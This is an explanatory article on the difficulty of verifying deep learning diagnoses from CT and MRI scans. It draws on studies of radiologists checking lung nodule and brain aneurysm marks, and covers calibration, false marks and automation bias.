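# Why clinicians find it hard to verify diagnoses that deep learning models make from MRI and CT scans

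## How scans are read and what it means to check a model's finding

Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) show the inside of the body as a stack of thin cross-sections, or slices. A CT scanner computes the slices from X-rays that cross the body at many angles, and an MRI scanner computes them from radio signals that hydrogen atoms give off in a strong magnetic field. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, reads the slices and writes a report for the doctor treating the patient. Over the past decade, hospitals have begun to run deep learning models on the same scans. Developers fit these models to large numbers of example images instead of writing rules for them, and many of the models mark suspected disease without an explanation. The radiologist then has to verify the finding, which means using other evidence to decide whether it is right for this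 patient.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the medical devices it has authorised that use artificial intelligence (AI). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,230 radiology devices among the 1,614 on the list in September 2026. Across all specialties, he counted 335 authorisations in 2025, up from 18 in 2016. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) also gives a total of 1,614 and dates the latest decision to 29 June.

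The FDA's list has 1,230 radiology products that use AI, but only some of them detect disease. An earlier edition, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023), includes under radiology ultrasound machines, a portable MRI scanner and software for building images from raw scanner data, along with programs that detect bleeding in the brain or clots in the lungs. The agency identifies devices mainly by the AI terms in their public summaries, and its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page warns that the list is not comprehensive. The count also doesn't show how many hospitals use the products or whether patients benefit. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) notes the same limit in its own, similar tally.

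### How a radiologist reads a scan

Suppose a 62-year-old woman has a chest CT scan, and her right lung contains a nodule, a small, rounded spot of tissue denser than the lung around it. The nodule is 9 mm across. The scan covers about 30 cm of her body in slices 1 mm thick, which makes about 300 images, and the nodule appears on about nine of them.

A radiologist first searches the scan by scrolling up and down through the stack of slices, often one lung at a time. In a single slice, a blood vessel that crosses at a right angle makes the same round white dot as a nodule, but scrolling shows that the vessel continues into the slices above and below, while the nodule stops. The radiologist also goes through the stack more than once, because CT records a far wider range of densities than a screen can show in distinguishable greys. Lung, soft tissue and bone each need a different display setting,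 and a nodule that is plain in the lung setting may vanish in the others. An MRI scanner makes several series of images of the same region, each of which brings out a different property of the tissue, and the radiologist compares a suspicious spot across them.

Then he judges what he has found. A smooth nodule full of calcium is usually the remains of an old infection, while one with spikes running out into the lung worries him more. Next, he opens the earlier scans. If the nodule already measured 9 mm three years ago, it is very probably harmless. If it measured 4 mm last year, it is growing, and the woman may need a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample of the tissue, often with a needle. Her history can also change the reading, for example if she smoked for decades, had bowel cancer five years ago that may have spread, or had pneumonia last month. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration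 in radiology* (2026), a review article, lists this clinical context, common sense and medical judgement as what the human contributes to any partnership with a model. Radiologists' training also helps them notice scans that do not fit the usual pattern.

### How a model produces its output

The developer of a nodule model begins with thousands of CT scans and a label for each nodule. The label might be an outline that a radiologist drew, a biopsy result, or a later entry in a cancer register. The model itself is a network of simple arithmetic steps in many layers, with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training is a loop. From a scan the network computes an output *p* between 0 and 1. A formula compares *p* with the label *y* (say, 1 for malignant and 0 for benign), and the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.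 A common measure of the error is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

An output of 0.87 gives a loss of 0.14 on this measure if the nodule was malignant and 2.04 if it was benign, so confident mistakes change the parameters most. After many passes through the scans, the developer usually freezes the parameters, and hospitals run the network unchanged.

The model can mark a suspicious spot for the radiologist with a box, outline or colour. It can also report its score, *p*. A triage tool flags scans whose scores pass a set threshold and moves them towards the front of the reading list. In one hospital deployment that *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites, this reordering cut the mean time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for CT scans that showed clots in the lung arteries. The woman's scan comes back with a box around the nodule and a score of 0.87.

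A deep learning model gives its finding without a reason. *On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Reyes, Meier and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with a much simpler model that estimates the likelihood of cancer from smoking, age and family history, with one weight for each. A doctor can compare the weight on smoking with what she knows and object if it seems wrong. A deep network starts from the brightness values in the scan, and a doctor who inspected its millions of parameters would not find one for smoking or for a spiky edge. Access to the parameters therefore doesn't solve the problem. As Reyes and colleagues point out, a person could in theory follow every computation in the network, but the result would just be a very long sum. This inability to see what in the scan led to the model's output is called opacity. It remains when the model draws a box around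 its finding, because the box shows the location but not which features there raised the score.

A model can perform well while relying on the wrong features of an image, which is one reason its opacity matters. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, collects examples. The clearest come from chest X-rays, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it occurs with CT or MRI. Models for detecting a collapsed lung relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model does well on a test set full of treated patients but fails on untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

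The model also has less information than the radiologist. A typical nodule detector uses only one CT scan. It doesn't take account of the earlier scans, the symptoms on the referral form or the bowel cancer, so the score is 0.87 whether the nodule has doubled in size in a year or stayed the same for three. Some systems do compare scans over time or add data from the patient's record. Radiologists need to know which kind they are using, because they can count the patient's history as fresh evidence only if the model hasn't already used it.

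### What a score of 0.87 means

In a typical network, the last step takes a weighted sum, *z*, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For the woman's nodule, *z* was about 1.9, which gives a score of 0.87. That score can be read as a probability of cancer only if someone has compared the model's scores with the eventual diagnoses and found that about 87 per cent of nodules with scores near 0.87 were malignant. Statisticians call such scores calibrated. A model can rank nodules well, with most of the cancers near the top, and still be poorly calibrated.

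A model's calibration holds only for patients like those used to check it. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a woman's nodule a score of 0.87, and half the nodules in the developer's test were malignant. The score then means odds of 0.87 to 0.13, or 6.7 to 1, that a nodule is malignant. At her clinic one nodule in twenty is malignant, so the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. If malignant nodules look the same in both places, and harmless ones do too, the odds for her nodule are 6.7 to 19, a probability of about 26 per cent, although the screen still shows 0.87.

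The model computes a score for any scan, including that of an outlier case, a patient whose scan or history departs from the usual pattern. Someone whose lungs are heavily scarred from tuberculosis gets a score to two decimal places, just as a typical patient does. The score therefore doesn't measure how closely a patient resembles those in the training data.

### What would settle the claim

A radiologist also has to ask what the 0.87 is a score for, which depends on the labels the developer used to train the model. If the labels were outlines that radiologists drew, the score concerns whether a nodule is there. If they were biopsy results, it concerns whether the nodule is malignant. If they were entries from a cancer register, it may concern whether the woman will have lung cancer within, say, five years. These scores can look identical on the screen, but checking them requires different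 evidence, which becomes available at very different times.

| Claim | What settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| There is a nodule in the box | A careful look at the slices; in doubtful cases a second reader or a repeat scan | Usually within minutes |
| The nodule is malignant | Tissue from a biopsy or an operation, or else growth (or its absence) on later scans | Days to weeks for tissue; months to years for scans |
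| The woman will develop lung cancer within five years | Her health over the whole period | At the diagnosis, if there is one; otherwise after five years |

Researchers who test a model have to choose some evidence to treat as the truth, called the reference standard. It may be a biopsy, later scans or the judgment of an expert panel, and each has its faults. Experts disagree about whether a faint spot is a nodule. A biopsy needle can miss the cancerous part of a nodule, so a benign result does not always rule out cancer. The needle can also collapse a lung, so doctors don't biopsy every nodule, and many are considered benign only because they have not grown on later scans.

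Forecasts are also hard to check against a single patient's outcome. If the woman is free of cancer after five years, the forecast may still have been right, because a score of 0.87 implies that 13 of every 100 such patients will stay free of it. Only the outcomes of a large group can show that the scores are too high. Some MRI software makes forecasts of this type too. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) for one week in October includes brain MRI software that may help predict whether mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking short of dementia, will progress to Alzheimer's disease.

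### Ways to check before the answer is in

The radiologist rarely has a biopsy result on the day of the scan, let alone five years of follow-up. To check a model's finding, the radiologist can look at the scan again, examine the model's reasons, or rely on the model's track record.

To check a finding by looking again, a radiologist needs something visible, a mark showing where it is, and time. He has all three for the woman's nodule. He scrolls through the nine slices, sees that the spot begins and ends, and confirms in under a minute that it is a nodule. Its edge and density give him partial evidence about whether it is malignant. The slices may not help him check a five-year forecast, because nobody knows what he should look for. Checking a scan on which the model marked nothing takes much longer than checking a marked spot, because he has to search all 300 images, as he would have without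 the model.

A second look adds information because people and models tend to make different errors. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* attributes human errors mostly to perception, fatigue and distraction, and model errors to unfamiliar data and missing context, with only partial overlap between them. But a radiologist who checks a model's finding has already seen its box and score. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence or without looking for any. The paper describes trainees as especially prone to it. A radiologist who glances at the box, sees something greyish and agrees has done little to verify the finding. Reading the scan before turning on the model's marks helps guard against this bias, but takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save. The radiologist also has to be willing to override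 the model by reporting the opposite of its finding.

To examine a model's reasons, a clinician needs an explanation of its output. Vendors can supply one, for instance as a heatmap, a colour overlay of the image regions that most affected the output. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually used, but a clinician can judge by eye only whether it is plausible, meaning that it looks medically right. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* regards plausible but unfaithful explanations as the more worrying kind, since nobody can tell them from faithful ones by inspection. It adds that different explanation methods often disagree about the same image, and warns against choosing the one that matches clinical intuition. A display that highlighted the spiky edge of the woman's nodule would therefore be weak evidence until someone had tested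 whether the model's score depended on that edge.

Relying on the track record means treating the model like a blood test. Few doctors could explain the chemistry in the analyser, but they trust the result because such results have so often proved right. The basic measures of a test's record are sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a prostate MRI reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret the same scans with and without a model's help. The study had 61 readers from 17 countries assess 360 examinations. With the model, their sensitivity for clinically significant cancer rose from 94.3 to 96.8 per cent and their specificity from 46.7 to 50.1 per cent, when a middling level of suspicion counted as positive. They therefore caught nearly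 every such cancer with the model's help, but also flagged about half of the men who had none.

A man with a positive result wants a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It depends on how common the disease is. If 30 men in 100 have significant cancer, the assisted readers would flag 29 of them and 35 of the other 70, giving a positive predictive value of 45 per cent. If only 10 in 100 have it, the value drops to 18 per cent, even though the readers' skill hasn't changed.

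A model's track record helps with the woman's nodule only if somebody measured it against a sound reference standard, in patients like her and on a scanner like hers. Performance may fall when a hospital's equipment or scanning protocol differs from the developer's. Such records can be hard to find. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 listed devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route. A manufacturer using this route must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but, he notes, does not have to run new clinical trials. The FDA cautions that its public summaries omit most of the information an application may contain.

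TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices with FDA clearance up to December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, which enrol patients first and then collect the results, and companies led 32 of those trials. They found evaluations of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for three devices. These counts are bleak, but they bear more on whether devices help patients than on whether their findings are correct. A model with no prospective trial can still have respectable accuracy figures from stored scans. The search would also have missed trials that the public summaries don't link to. A radiologist checking a finding needs to know whether it is correct, which is a narrower question than whether the device benefits patients, but may still be unable to find out.

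Even a high accuracy is an average over the patients in the test. Suppose the model was right about nine in ten nodules in a test of several thousand people, and the woman has had part of her right lung removed. If the test included only a dozen patients like her, or none, the radiologist can't assume the same accuracy applies to her.

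## Lung nodules on CT: how radiologists examine a mark that comes without reasons

Radiologists can usually tell within minutes whether a marked spot is a nodule by looking at the slices again, but published studies rarely describe this second look. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment* (2023), a review of studies that compared reading with and without a model, reports that the studies often gave little detail about how radiologists used the model's output.

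For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina watched 40 radiologists at work in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours there, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. The radiologists were often training students and residents as they worked, so they explained much of their reasoning aloud, which makes the study unusually good evidence of how people check a model. It can't show how often the radiologists were right, because the researchers didn't have the patients' long-term outcomes.

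### What the radiologists saw, and when

Only the chest department's model worked on CT. The breast and bone-age models used X-ray images and appear here for comparison.

| Department | Task | Images | What the tool displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | Find lung nodules and judge the risk of cancer | A CT scan in 5 mm and 1 mm slices | A circle around a spot on the scan |
| Breast | Find abnormal areas and judge the risk of cancer | Four flat and four three-dimensional mammogram views | A star for a mass, a triangle for flecks of calcium, a plus sign for both |
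| Children's | Estimate how mature a child's skeleton is | One X-ray of the hand and wrist | An age in years and months, with "normal" or "abnormal" |

All three tools used neural networks, and published studies had found each about as accurate as radiologists. None gave a reason for its output.

In every department the radiologists formed their own view first. The chest radiologist searched the whole scan, reached a conclusion and only then clicked an icon to jump to the first circle. Regulators had cleared the tool for use in this order, but the radiologists also had their own reasons for following it. Lebovitz (2019), in *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier paper from the same fieldwork, quotes a chest radiologist who kept the marks off until the end because otherwise "my eyes just pop straight to what they marked". By contrast, in the two Beijing hospitals that *Measuring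 the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) describes, junior and senior radiologists can consult the nodule model while still working out the diagnosis.

A radiologist who has already reached his own conclusions about a scan can sort the tool's marks quickly. A circle around a nodule he has found needs no more work. If neither he nor the tool found anything, he can sign the report with more confidence, and several of the Urbanside radiologists said how much they enjoyed those cases. But in most of the chest cases that Lebovitz and her colleagues observed, the tool and the radiologist disagreed. Sometimes the tool left out a nodule that the radiologist had found, and more often it circled something he hadn't reported.

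### From an unexpected mark to a decision

When the model circled a spot they hadn't expected, the chest radiologists searched that small part of the scan again. They zoomed in, scrolled through the adjacent slices, changed the contrast and compared the spot with any earlier scans, much as they would in a first reading. Then they accepted the mark, overruled it, or combined it with their own findings.

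Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices", meaning what experts do to relate a model's claim to their own. The name is slightly misleading, since the radiologist examines only the scan, not the model.

After one radiologist, Dr. T, had finished reading a scan, the tool marked three possible nodules he hadn't flagged. He was puzzled and examined each one, then overruled one mark and added the other two nodules to his findings. Another radiologist, Dr. F, got two unexpected marks and dismissed both within moments because he recognised them as parts of the bones that stick out into the chest and can look like nodules.

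Dr. F's override was well founded because he could say what the model had marked and why it might look like a nodule. Dr. T's two additions are harder to assess. The circles may have helped him find two nodules he had overlooked, or they may have led him to see nodules in ambiguous tissue. The paper reports no later scan or biopsy that would show which.

It is also unclear how often such checks changed a report. According to the 2022 paper, chest radiologists regularly updated their opinions after examining the marks. In 2019, however, Lebovitz wrote that the marks rarely led to meaningful changes in either the chest or the breast department, because the radiologists concluded that most were false. The difference may be partly because the 2019 passage treats the two departments together and quotes mainly breast radiologists, who liked their tool much less. Neither paper gives a count of changed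 chest reports.

The chest radiologists did value the marks. When a technical fault stopped the marks from loading one afternoon, Dr. V messaged the technician, telephoned him, and read another scan while she waited. Finally, she went back through the first scan several more times and reluctantly wrote the report without the marks. She explained that the tool occasionally marked something real that she had looked at and ignored.

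### Why the other departments dismissed their tools

Breast radiologists usually glanced at an unexpected mark and moved on. One of them, Dr. C, could not see why the tool had marked some flecks of calcium but not others that looked identical to her. In the children's department, the tool's bone age roughly matched the radiologist's in about a third of cases, and Lebovitz's earlier paper reports that radiologists corrected it in over 68 per cent. Dr. D estimated one boy's bone age at between 8 and 9 years, while the tool's estimate was between 9 and 10. She rechecked the X-ray and the textbook of standard images, found nothing new, and kept her answer.

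Time pressure alone does not seem to explain what happened in the breast department. Its radiologists each evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case, but the chest radiologists were also under pressure to work fast and still found the extra time. Dr. D also spent extra time but learned nothing from it.

The breast radiologists themselves blamed false marks. The field study doesn't count these, so it can't show whether the breast tool produced more of them than the chest tool did. Nodule models can produce many. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial products on the CT scans of 102 patients at a Japanese university hospital. The products made 5.28 and 7.97 false marks per scan, compared with 1.61 and 3.56 for two radiologists reading without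 help. All the patients had confirmed or suspected lung cancer and the slices were 5 mm thick, so the figures may not apply to other hospitals. Common causes of the false marks were forks in blood vessels and structures of bone and cartilage, such as the joints between the ribs and the breastbone. These structures are much like the bones that Dr. F recognised. A chest radiologist can perhaps tolerate several such marks per scan because each takes only seconds to explain.

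The kind of judgement probably matters more. Chest radiologists worried most about whether they had found and recognised every nodule, and a circle around an overlooked spot helps directly with that. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality they could already see was malignant. A star on that abnormality shows that the model classified it as suspicious, but gives them no new evidence to weigh. A bone age has no location, so Dr. D had no particular area to check.

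The chest radiologist can also test a mark in several ways on a CT scan, while the bone-age radiologist has only one image. The breast radiologists had earlier mammograms and sometimes ultrasound. They used both when forming their own opinions, but seldom went back to them because of a mark. Having enough images to check a mark properly doesn't mean a busy radiologist will do so.

Lebovitz and colleagues propose three possible causes: how much the tool reduces the radiologist's uncertainty, how much time the radiologist has, and how rich the images are. They sensibly leave the choice between them to future research. The study covered only three departments in one hospital, and the chest department had several advantages at once, so nobody could separate the causes using these data.

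### The question a second look leaves open

Dr. V once asked of the chest tool, "How does [the AI tool] know that this is a nodule, but this isn't?" She can't find that out by zooming and scrolling through the scan.

Suppose the model circles one 5 mm spot and leaves a similar spot, 2 cm away, unmarked. The radiologist scrolls through both and decides that both are nodules. He has verified the mark and found an omission, but he doesn't know why the model marked only one. It may have responded to a difference in density too slight for him to see. The two scores may have been almost equal, one just above the threshold and one just below. Or the model may have responded to something irrelevant, such as noise in the image. The first explanation would be a reason to take its next mark more seriously, and the last a reason to take it less seriously. Since he can't tell which is true, he learns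 little from checking this mark about when the model is likely to fail. This is a particular problem for a patient with unusual anatomy, because he can't work out whether the anatomy affects whatever the model relies on.

A radiologist who takes a second look also relies on the same eyes and the same scan as the first time. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, told Knowable Magazine in 2026 that radiologists who see nothing wrong at the marked spot have to ask whether the model is mistaken or has picked up something too subtle for them to see.

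*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on how radiologists respond when a model gives more information about the nodules it marks. The 20 readers came from seven Dutch hospitals. Most were qualified radiologists, and three were still in training. Each assessed seven CT scans, first alone and then with the model's marks, which made 140 assessments. The model also classified each nodule as benign or malignant and gave a confidence level. Half the readers were also shown each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location.

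Seeing the marks changed the readers' assessments fairly little. Readers changed their nodule count in 27 of the 140 assessments, usually by adding nodules. They changed their estimate of the probability of cancer in 32 and their follow-up advice in 12. Two expert radiologists judged the advice using published guidelines, and the number of assessments with correct advice rose from 94 to 100.

Their confidence changed more. In 75 assessments, readers became more confident about the nodules they had reported, although they and the model had found exactly the same nodules in only 26 assessments. Confidence therefore rose in at least 49 assessments where the two lists of nodules differed. The researchers suggest that an extra check makes radiologists feel safer whether or not they agree with it. Some of this confidence may be justified, since a reader who has looked at an extra mark and ruled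 it out has checked more of the scan. But confidence rose far more often than the advice improved.

Trust in the model fell among readers who saw the lists of features, but did not change significantly among those who saw only the marks and classifications. Some readers had noticed that nodules with similar listed features got different predictions. The lists made this inconsistency easier to see but did not answer Dr. V's question.

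Two radiologists had written the lists, but the participants didn't know that the lists hadn't come from the model. The explanations were therefore plausible but could not be faithful to the model's reasoning, so the experiment can't show how radiologists would respond to a model's real reasons. Every scan came from a patient with lung cancer, so extra suspicion was nearly always appropriate, and the study could not measure the harm that false marks do to healthy people. The study was also small, and several of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes medical imaging equipment.

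### Which marks to veto

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, argues in Knowable Magazine that radiologists should keep checking chest CT scans themselves even if a model finds more nodules than they do. In his hypothetical example, the model finds 95 per cent of nodules and radiologists find 90 per cent. He says radiologists will still find some of the 5 per cent that the model misses, because people and machines make different mistakes.

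How many more nodules a radiologist and a model could find together than alone depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose that, of 1,000 nodules, the model marks 950 and the radiologist, reading alone, finds 900. If the radiologist also misses all 50 nodules that the model misses, together they still find only 950. If their misses are independent, the radiologist finds 90 per cent of the 50 that the model misses, or 45, and together they find 995.

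The Japanese comparison suggests that the misses of radiologists and software are only partly independent. One of the two radiologists was more likely to miss faint, hazy nodules than solid ones, while one product did worse on large masses and on scans with ten or more nodules. But both that radiologist and the other product had trouble with nodules near the centre of the lung.

Even if 995 is possible, the radiologist has to accept all the correct marks to get there. He found 900 of the nodules himself, and the other 95 are nodules he missed but the model marked. If he rejects all 95 marks, he ends up with 900, as if he had no model. If he accepts fewer than 50 of them, he will find fewer nodules with the model's help than the 950 the model would have found by itself.

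If he accepted every mark, he would also accept the false ones. Suppose the 1,000 nodules are spread over 300 scans and the model makes five false marks per scan, close to the rate of the better Japanese product. He then faces 1,500 false marks along with the 95 real ones, so only about one unexpected mark in 17 is a nodule, and it is at a spot he has already passed over once. This makes it hard to judge the marks well, because a radiologist who rejects every unexpected one will be right about 16 times out of 17.

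A lung screening programme in Brazil shows the same problem with whole scans. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program* (2025), the software rated 272 of 779 scans positive, meaning they showed nodules suspicious enough to need closer follow-up. Expert radiologists agreed about only 136 of them, and rated just 11 scans positive that the software had rated negative. Relying on the software alone would have nearly doubled the number of positive scans, from 147 to 272. Of the 790 people in the programme, nine had lung cancer.

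Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that departments should monitor how often each radiologist agrees with the model. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and a radiologist accepts 99 of every 100 results, she would talk to that radiologist. This would catch radiologists who accept nearly everything, but an agreement rate of 95 per cent wouldn't show that a radiologist can spot the model's errors. Someone who rejected five results in every 100 at random would have the same rate and still accept almost all of the errors. The department also needs to find out which of the rejected results were wrong.

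Experiments suggest that radiologists accept enough of the real marks to benefit, along with some false ones. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of nodule reading on CT. Sensitivity was 39 per cent higher, in relative terms, when readers used software (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 79 per cent). False positives per scan rose in four of the five studies that reported them. The effect on reading time was unclear. The researchers call their findings exploratory because results varied widely between studies and some of the software predates deep learning.

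In everyday practice at Massachusetts General Hospital, radiologists seem to have often rejected an AI tool's findings. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared the nodule tool's output with the radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive scans. The 18 chest specialists who wrote the reports could see the output as they worked. The tool and the report agreed fully on only 104 scans (16 per cent). In 340 scans, the disagreement involved an actionable nodule, meaning one that could affect the patient's follow-up. A senior radiologist reviewed all 546 scans with a disagreement and sided with the original report in all but two.

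The tool's very poor result comes from a comparison whose design favoured the radiologists. The reviewer, one of the paper's three authors, saw both the report and the tool's output, and had no biopsies or later scans as an independent check on either. The count of actionable nodules is also doubtful, because the paper's definition generally starts at 6 mm, yet its examples of missed actionable nodules include one of 4 mm and one of 2 mm.

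A nodule the tool misses may also make no difference to the patient. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (2026), a different tool missed or under-rated 29 lesions on 990 scans. None was among the lung cancers doctors treated during the study, and all 29 counted as negative under newer criteria.

The Massachusetts figures also don't separate out the cases in which the tool helped. If a radiologist overlooked a nodule until the tool marked it, then checked the mark and added the nodule to the report, the study counted that as agreement. The figures therefore can't show how many nodules the radiologists would have missed without the tool. They also can't show how carefully the radiologists examined the marks they rejected.

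## Brain aneurysms on MRI: what a false mark does to the reader

To measure how a model's mark changes a radiologist's judgement, researchers need the same radiologist's opinion of the same scan with and without the mark. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) collected both opinions from nine readers in Munich for *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The readers looked for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in weak spots of an artery wall, on MRI scans of the brain's arteries. The model had wrongly marked at least one harmless spot on half of the scans.

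Roughly 2 per cent of people have a brain aneurysm, and most never have symptoms. If an aneurysm bursts, it bleeds around the brain, and *Worthwhile or Not?* (Mueller, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) puts the death rate from such bleeding at 25 to 50 per cent. But false alarms can also hurt patients. The most reliable test is catheter angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. The procedure can cause complications, so radiologists often recommend a later MRI scan instead.

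### Healthy arteries that look like aneurysms

Kim and colleagues used time-of-flight MR angiography, a type of MRI that shows flowing blood without injected dye. The scanner sends radio pulses into a slice so close together that still tissue has no time to recover between them and gives a weak signal. Blood that has just entered the slice has missed the earlier pulses, so it gives a strong signal. Arteries look bright on a dark background, and an aneurysm looks like a bright bump on the side of an artery, often only a few millimetres across.

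Five of the ten false marks were on vessel loops, where an artery bends back on itself. A slice through the bend can show a round bright spot beside the artery, as a slice through an aneurysm would. Three more marks were on infundibula, funnel-shaped widenings where a small branch leaves a larger artery. Unlike an aneurysm, an infundibulum has a branch continuing from its tip, but if that branch is too thin to show up on the scan, only the bump is visible. The other two were on perforators, very thin arteries that run from a large artery into the brain. A perforator also looks like a bump if the scan shows only its first millimetre or two.

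As with lung nodules, a radiologist can often tell whether a mark is false by looking again at the neighbouring slices, and can also rotate a three-dimensional reconstruction. But the slices in this study were 0.6 to 1.4 mm thick, so a funnel 2 mm wide appears on only a few of them, and sometimes the scan doesn't show enough to decide.

Other aneurysm software makes similar mistakes. Kuwabara, Ikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Comparison of Two Versions of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence System*, tested a Japanese product on 404 scans. The older version made 1.16 false marks per scan and the newer one 0.88. Nearly half of the older version's false marks were on the internal carotid artery, which winds into the skull and has several branches. Two neurosurgeons reviewed 103 of the newer version's false marks and judged 73 to be normal anatomy and 28 to be aneurysms or suspected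 aneurysms. The study counted only balloon-shaped aneurysms of at least 2 mm as correct, so some of the "false" marks may have been on real but very small aneurysms. Three of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

### Nine readers, with and without the marks

The 20 scans in the Munich experiment came from an outpatient practice that already used the software, a commercial product called mdbrain. Ten had at least one false mark, and the other ten had only correct marks. The readers included three residents with no more than a year's experience of brain imaging, three qualified radiologists, and three qualified neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nerves.

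The readers didn't know what the study was testing. Each assessed all 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart so that their memory of the scans would fade. They saw the marks on half of the scans in the first session and on the other half in the second. They rated each section of the arteries that supply the front of the brain on a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". For each suspected aneurysm, they recommended no follow-up, another MRI scan or catheter angiography.

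Each group of three readers gave 30 ratings of the falsely marked spots without the marks and 30 with them. Each cell in the table shows the figure without the marks first, then the figure with them.

| | Beginners | Radiologists | Neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless spots rated "certainly not present" | 63.3% → 23.3% | 60.0% → 46.7% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Follow-up recommended for those spots (out of 30) | 10 → 22 | 11 → 12 | 11 → 9 |
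| Sensitivity, per aneurysm | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity, per patient | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |
| Mean reading time in seconds | 228.2 → 164.1 | 156.5 → 126.2 | 153.5 → 117.9 |

The false marks made the beginners much more suspicious that there was an aneurysm. They were certain there was none in 19 of 30 ratings without the marks, but in only seven with them. The radiologists' ratings shifted in the same direction, but by too little to be statistically significant, and the neuroradiologists' ratings hardly changed.

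Without the marks, the three groups judged the harmless spots similarly. The neuroradiologists recommended follow-up for 11 of the 30 and the beginners for 10, so these spots were hard for everyone. Experience made a difference only once the marks were on the screen. One plausible reason is that a neuroradiologist who sees a mark on a bump already knows what harmless things it could be, like the chest radiologist who recognised bone in two of his marks. The model doesn't list these alternatives, so a beginner who can't think of one has only the mark to go on.

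The specificity figures don't capture all of the harm to patients. Kim and colleagues counted "likely not present" as a correct answer for a harmless spot, so a beginner who changed to it from "certainly not present" lost no accuracy. But the patient may still need another scan. In the 30 ratings made with the marks, beginners chose an answer other than "certainly not present" in 23 and recommended follow-up in 22. Nearly all of those recommendations were for MRI, and one was for catheter angiography, the same number as without the marks.

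The beginners also gained a lot from the model. The scans contained 12 aneurysms, so the three beginners had 36 chances between them to find one. At the reported rates, they missed about 11 without the marks and none with them. Some of this gain comes from the choice of scans. The researchers had picked ten scans because the model had correctly marked an aneurysm on them, so a beginner who accepted its marks on those scans was bound to do well. The more experienced readers had little room to improve because they found nearly every aneurysm unaided.

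All three groups read scans faster with the marks, by an average of 43 seconds per scan. But in another experiment, described in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025) found that help from a model lengthened reading times for both junior and senior radiologists and did not significantly raise their sensitivity. Whether a hospital would save time, and how much, probably depends on the software and on how radiologists use it.

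### Reasons for caution about the experiment

Each group had only three readers, so one very trusting beginner could account for much of the change. The 30 ratings also come from the same three people looking at the same ten scans, which makes them weaker evidence than 30 independent ratings. The researchers found a significant change among beginners but not among neuroradiologists, which suggests that experience protects readers, but they tested each group separately and didn't directly test whether the change differed between the groups.

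Kim and colleagues probably made the marks more influential by telling the readers to look at them before the original scan. The chest radiologists in the American field study used the reverse order. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls reading the scan first the easiest way to avoid anchoring on someone else's answer. The Munich experiment can't confirm this, because every reader used the same order.

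Before the first session, the researchers showed the readers five examples of the model's marks, all correct, to build their trust in it. Half of the scans that followed had false marks. A radiologist who used the software every day would soon learn how often it was wrong, and might discount its marks more. But the readers knew they were looking for aneurysms and had no waiting list to get through, so radiologists on a busy day might check the marks less carefully than they did.

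The reference standard was the opinion of two senior neuroradiologists, who agreed on all 20 scans. The most experienced of the nine readers, working without the model, also agreed with them on every scan. This agreement is reassuring, but people who look at the same images can make the same mistake, and only one patient had had catheter angiography. If a bump that the neuroradiologists judged harmless was really a small aneurysm, the beginners who became suspicious of it were right.

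### What a flag means when few patients have an aneurysm

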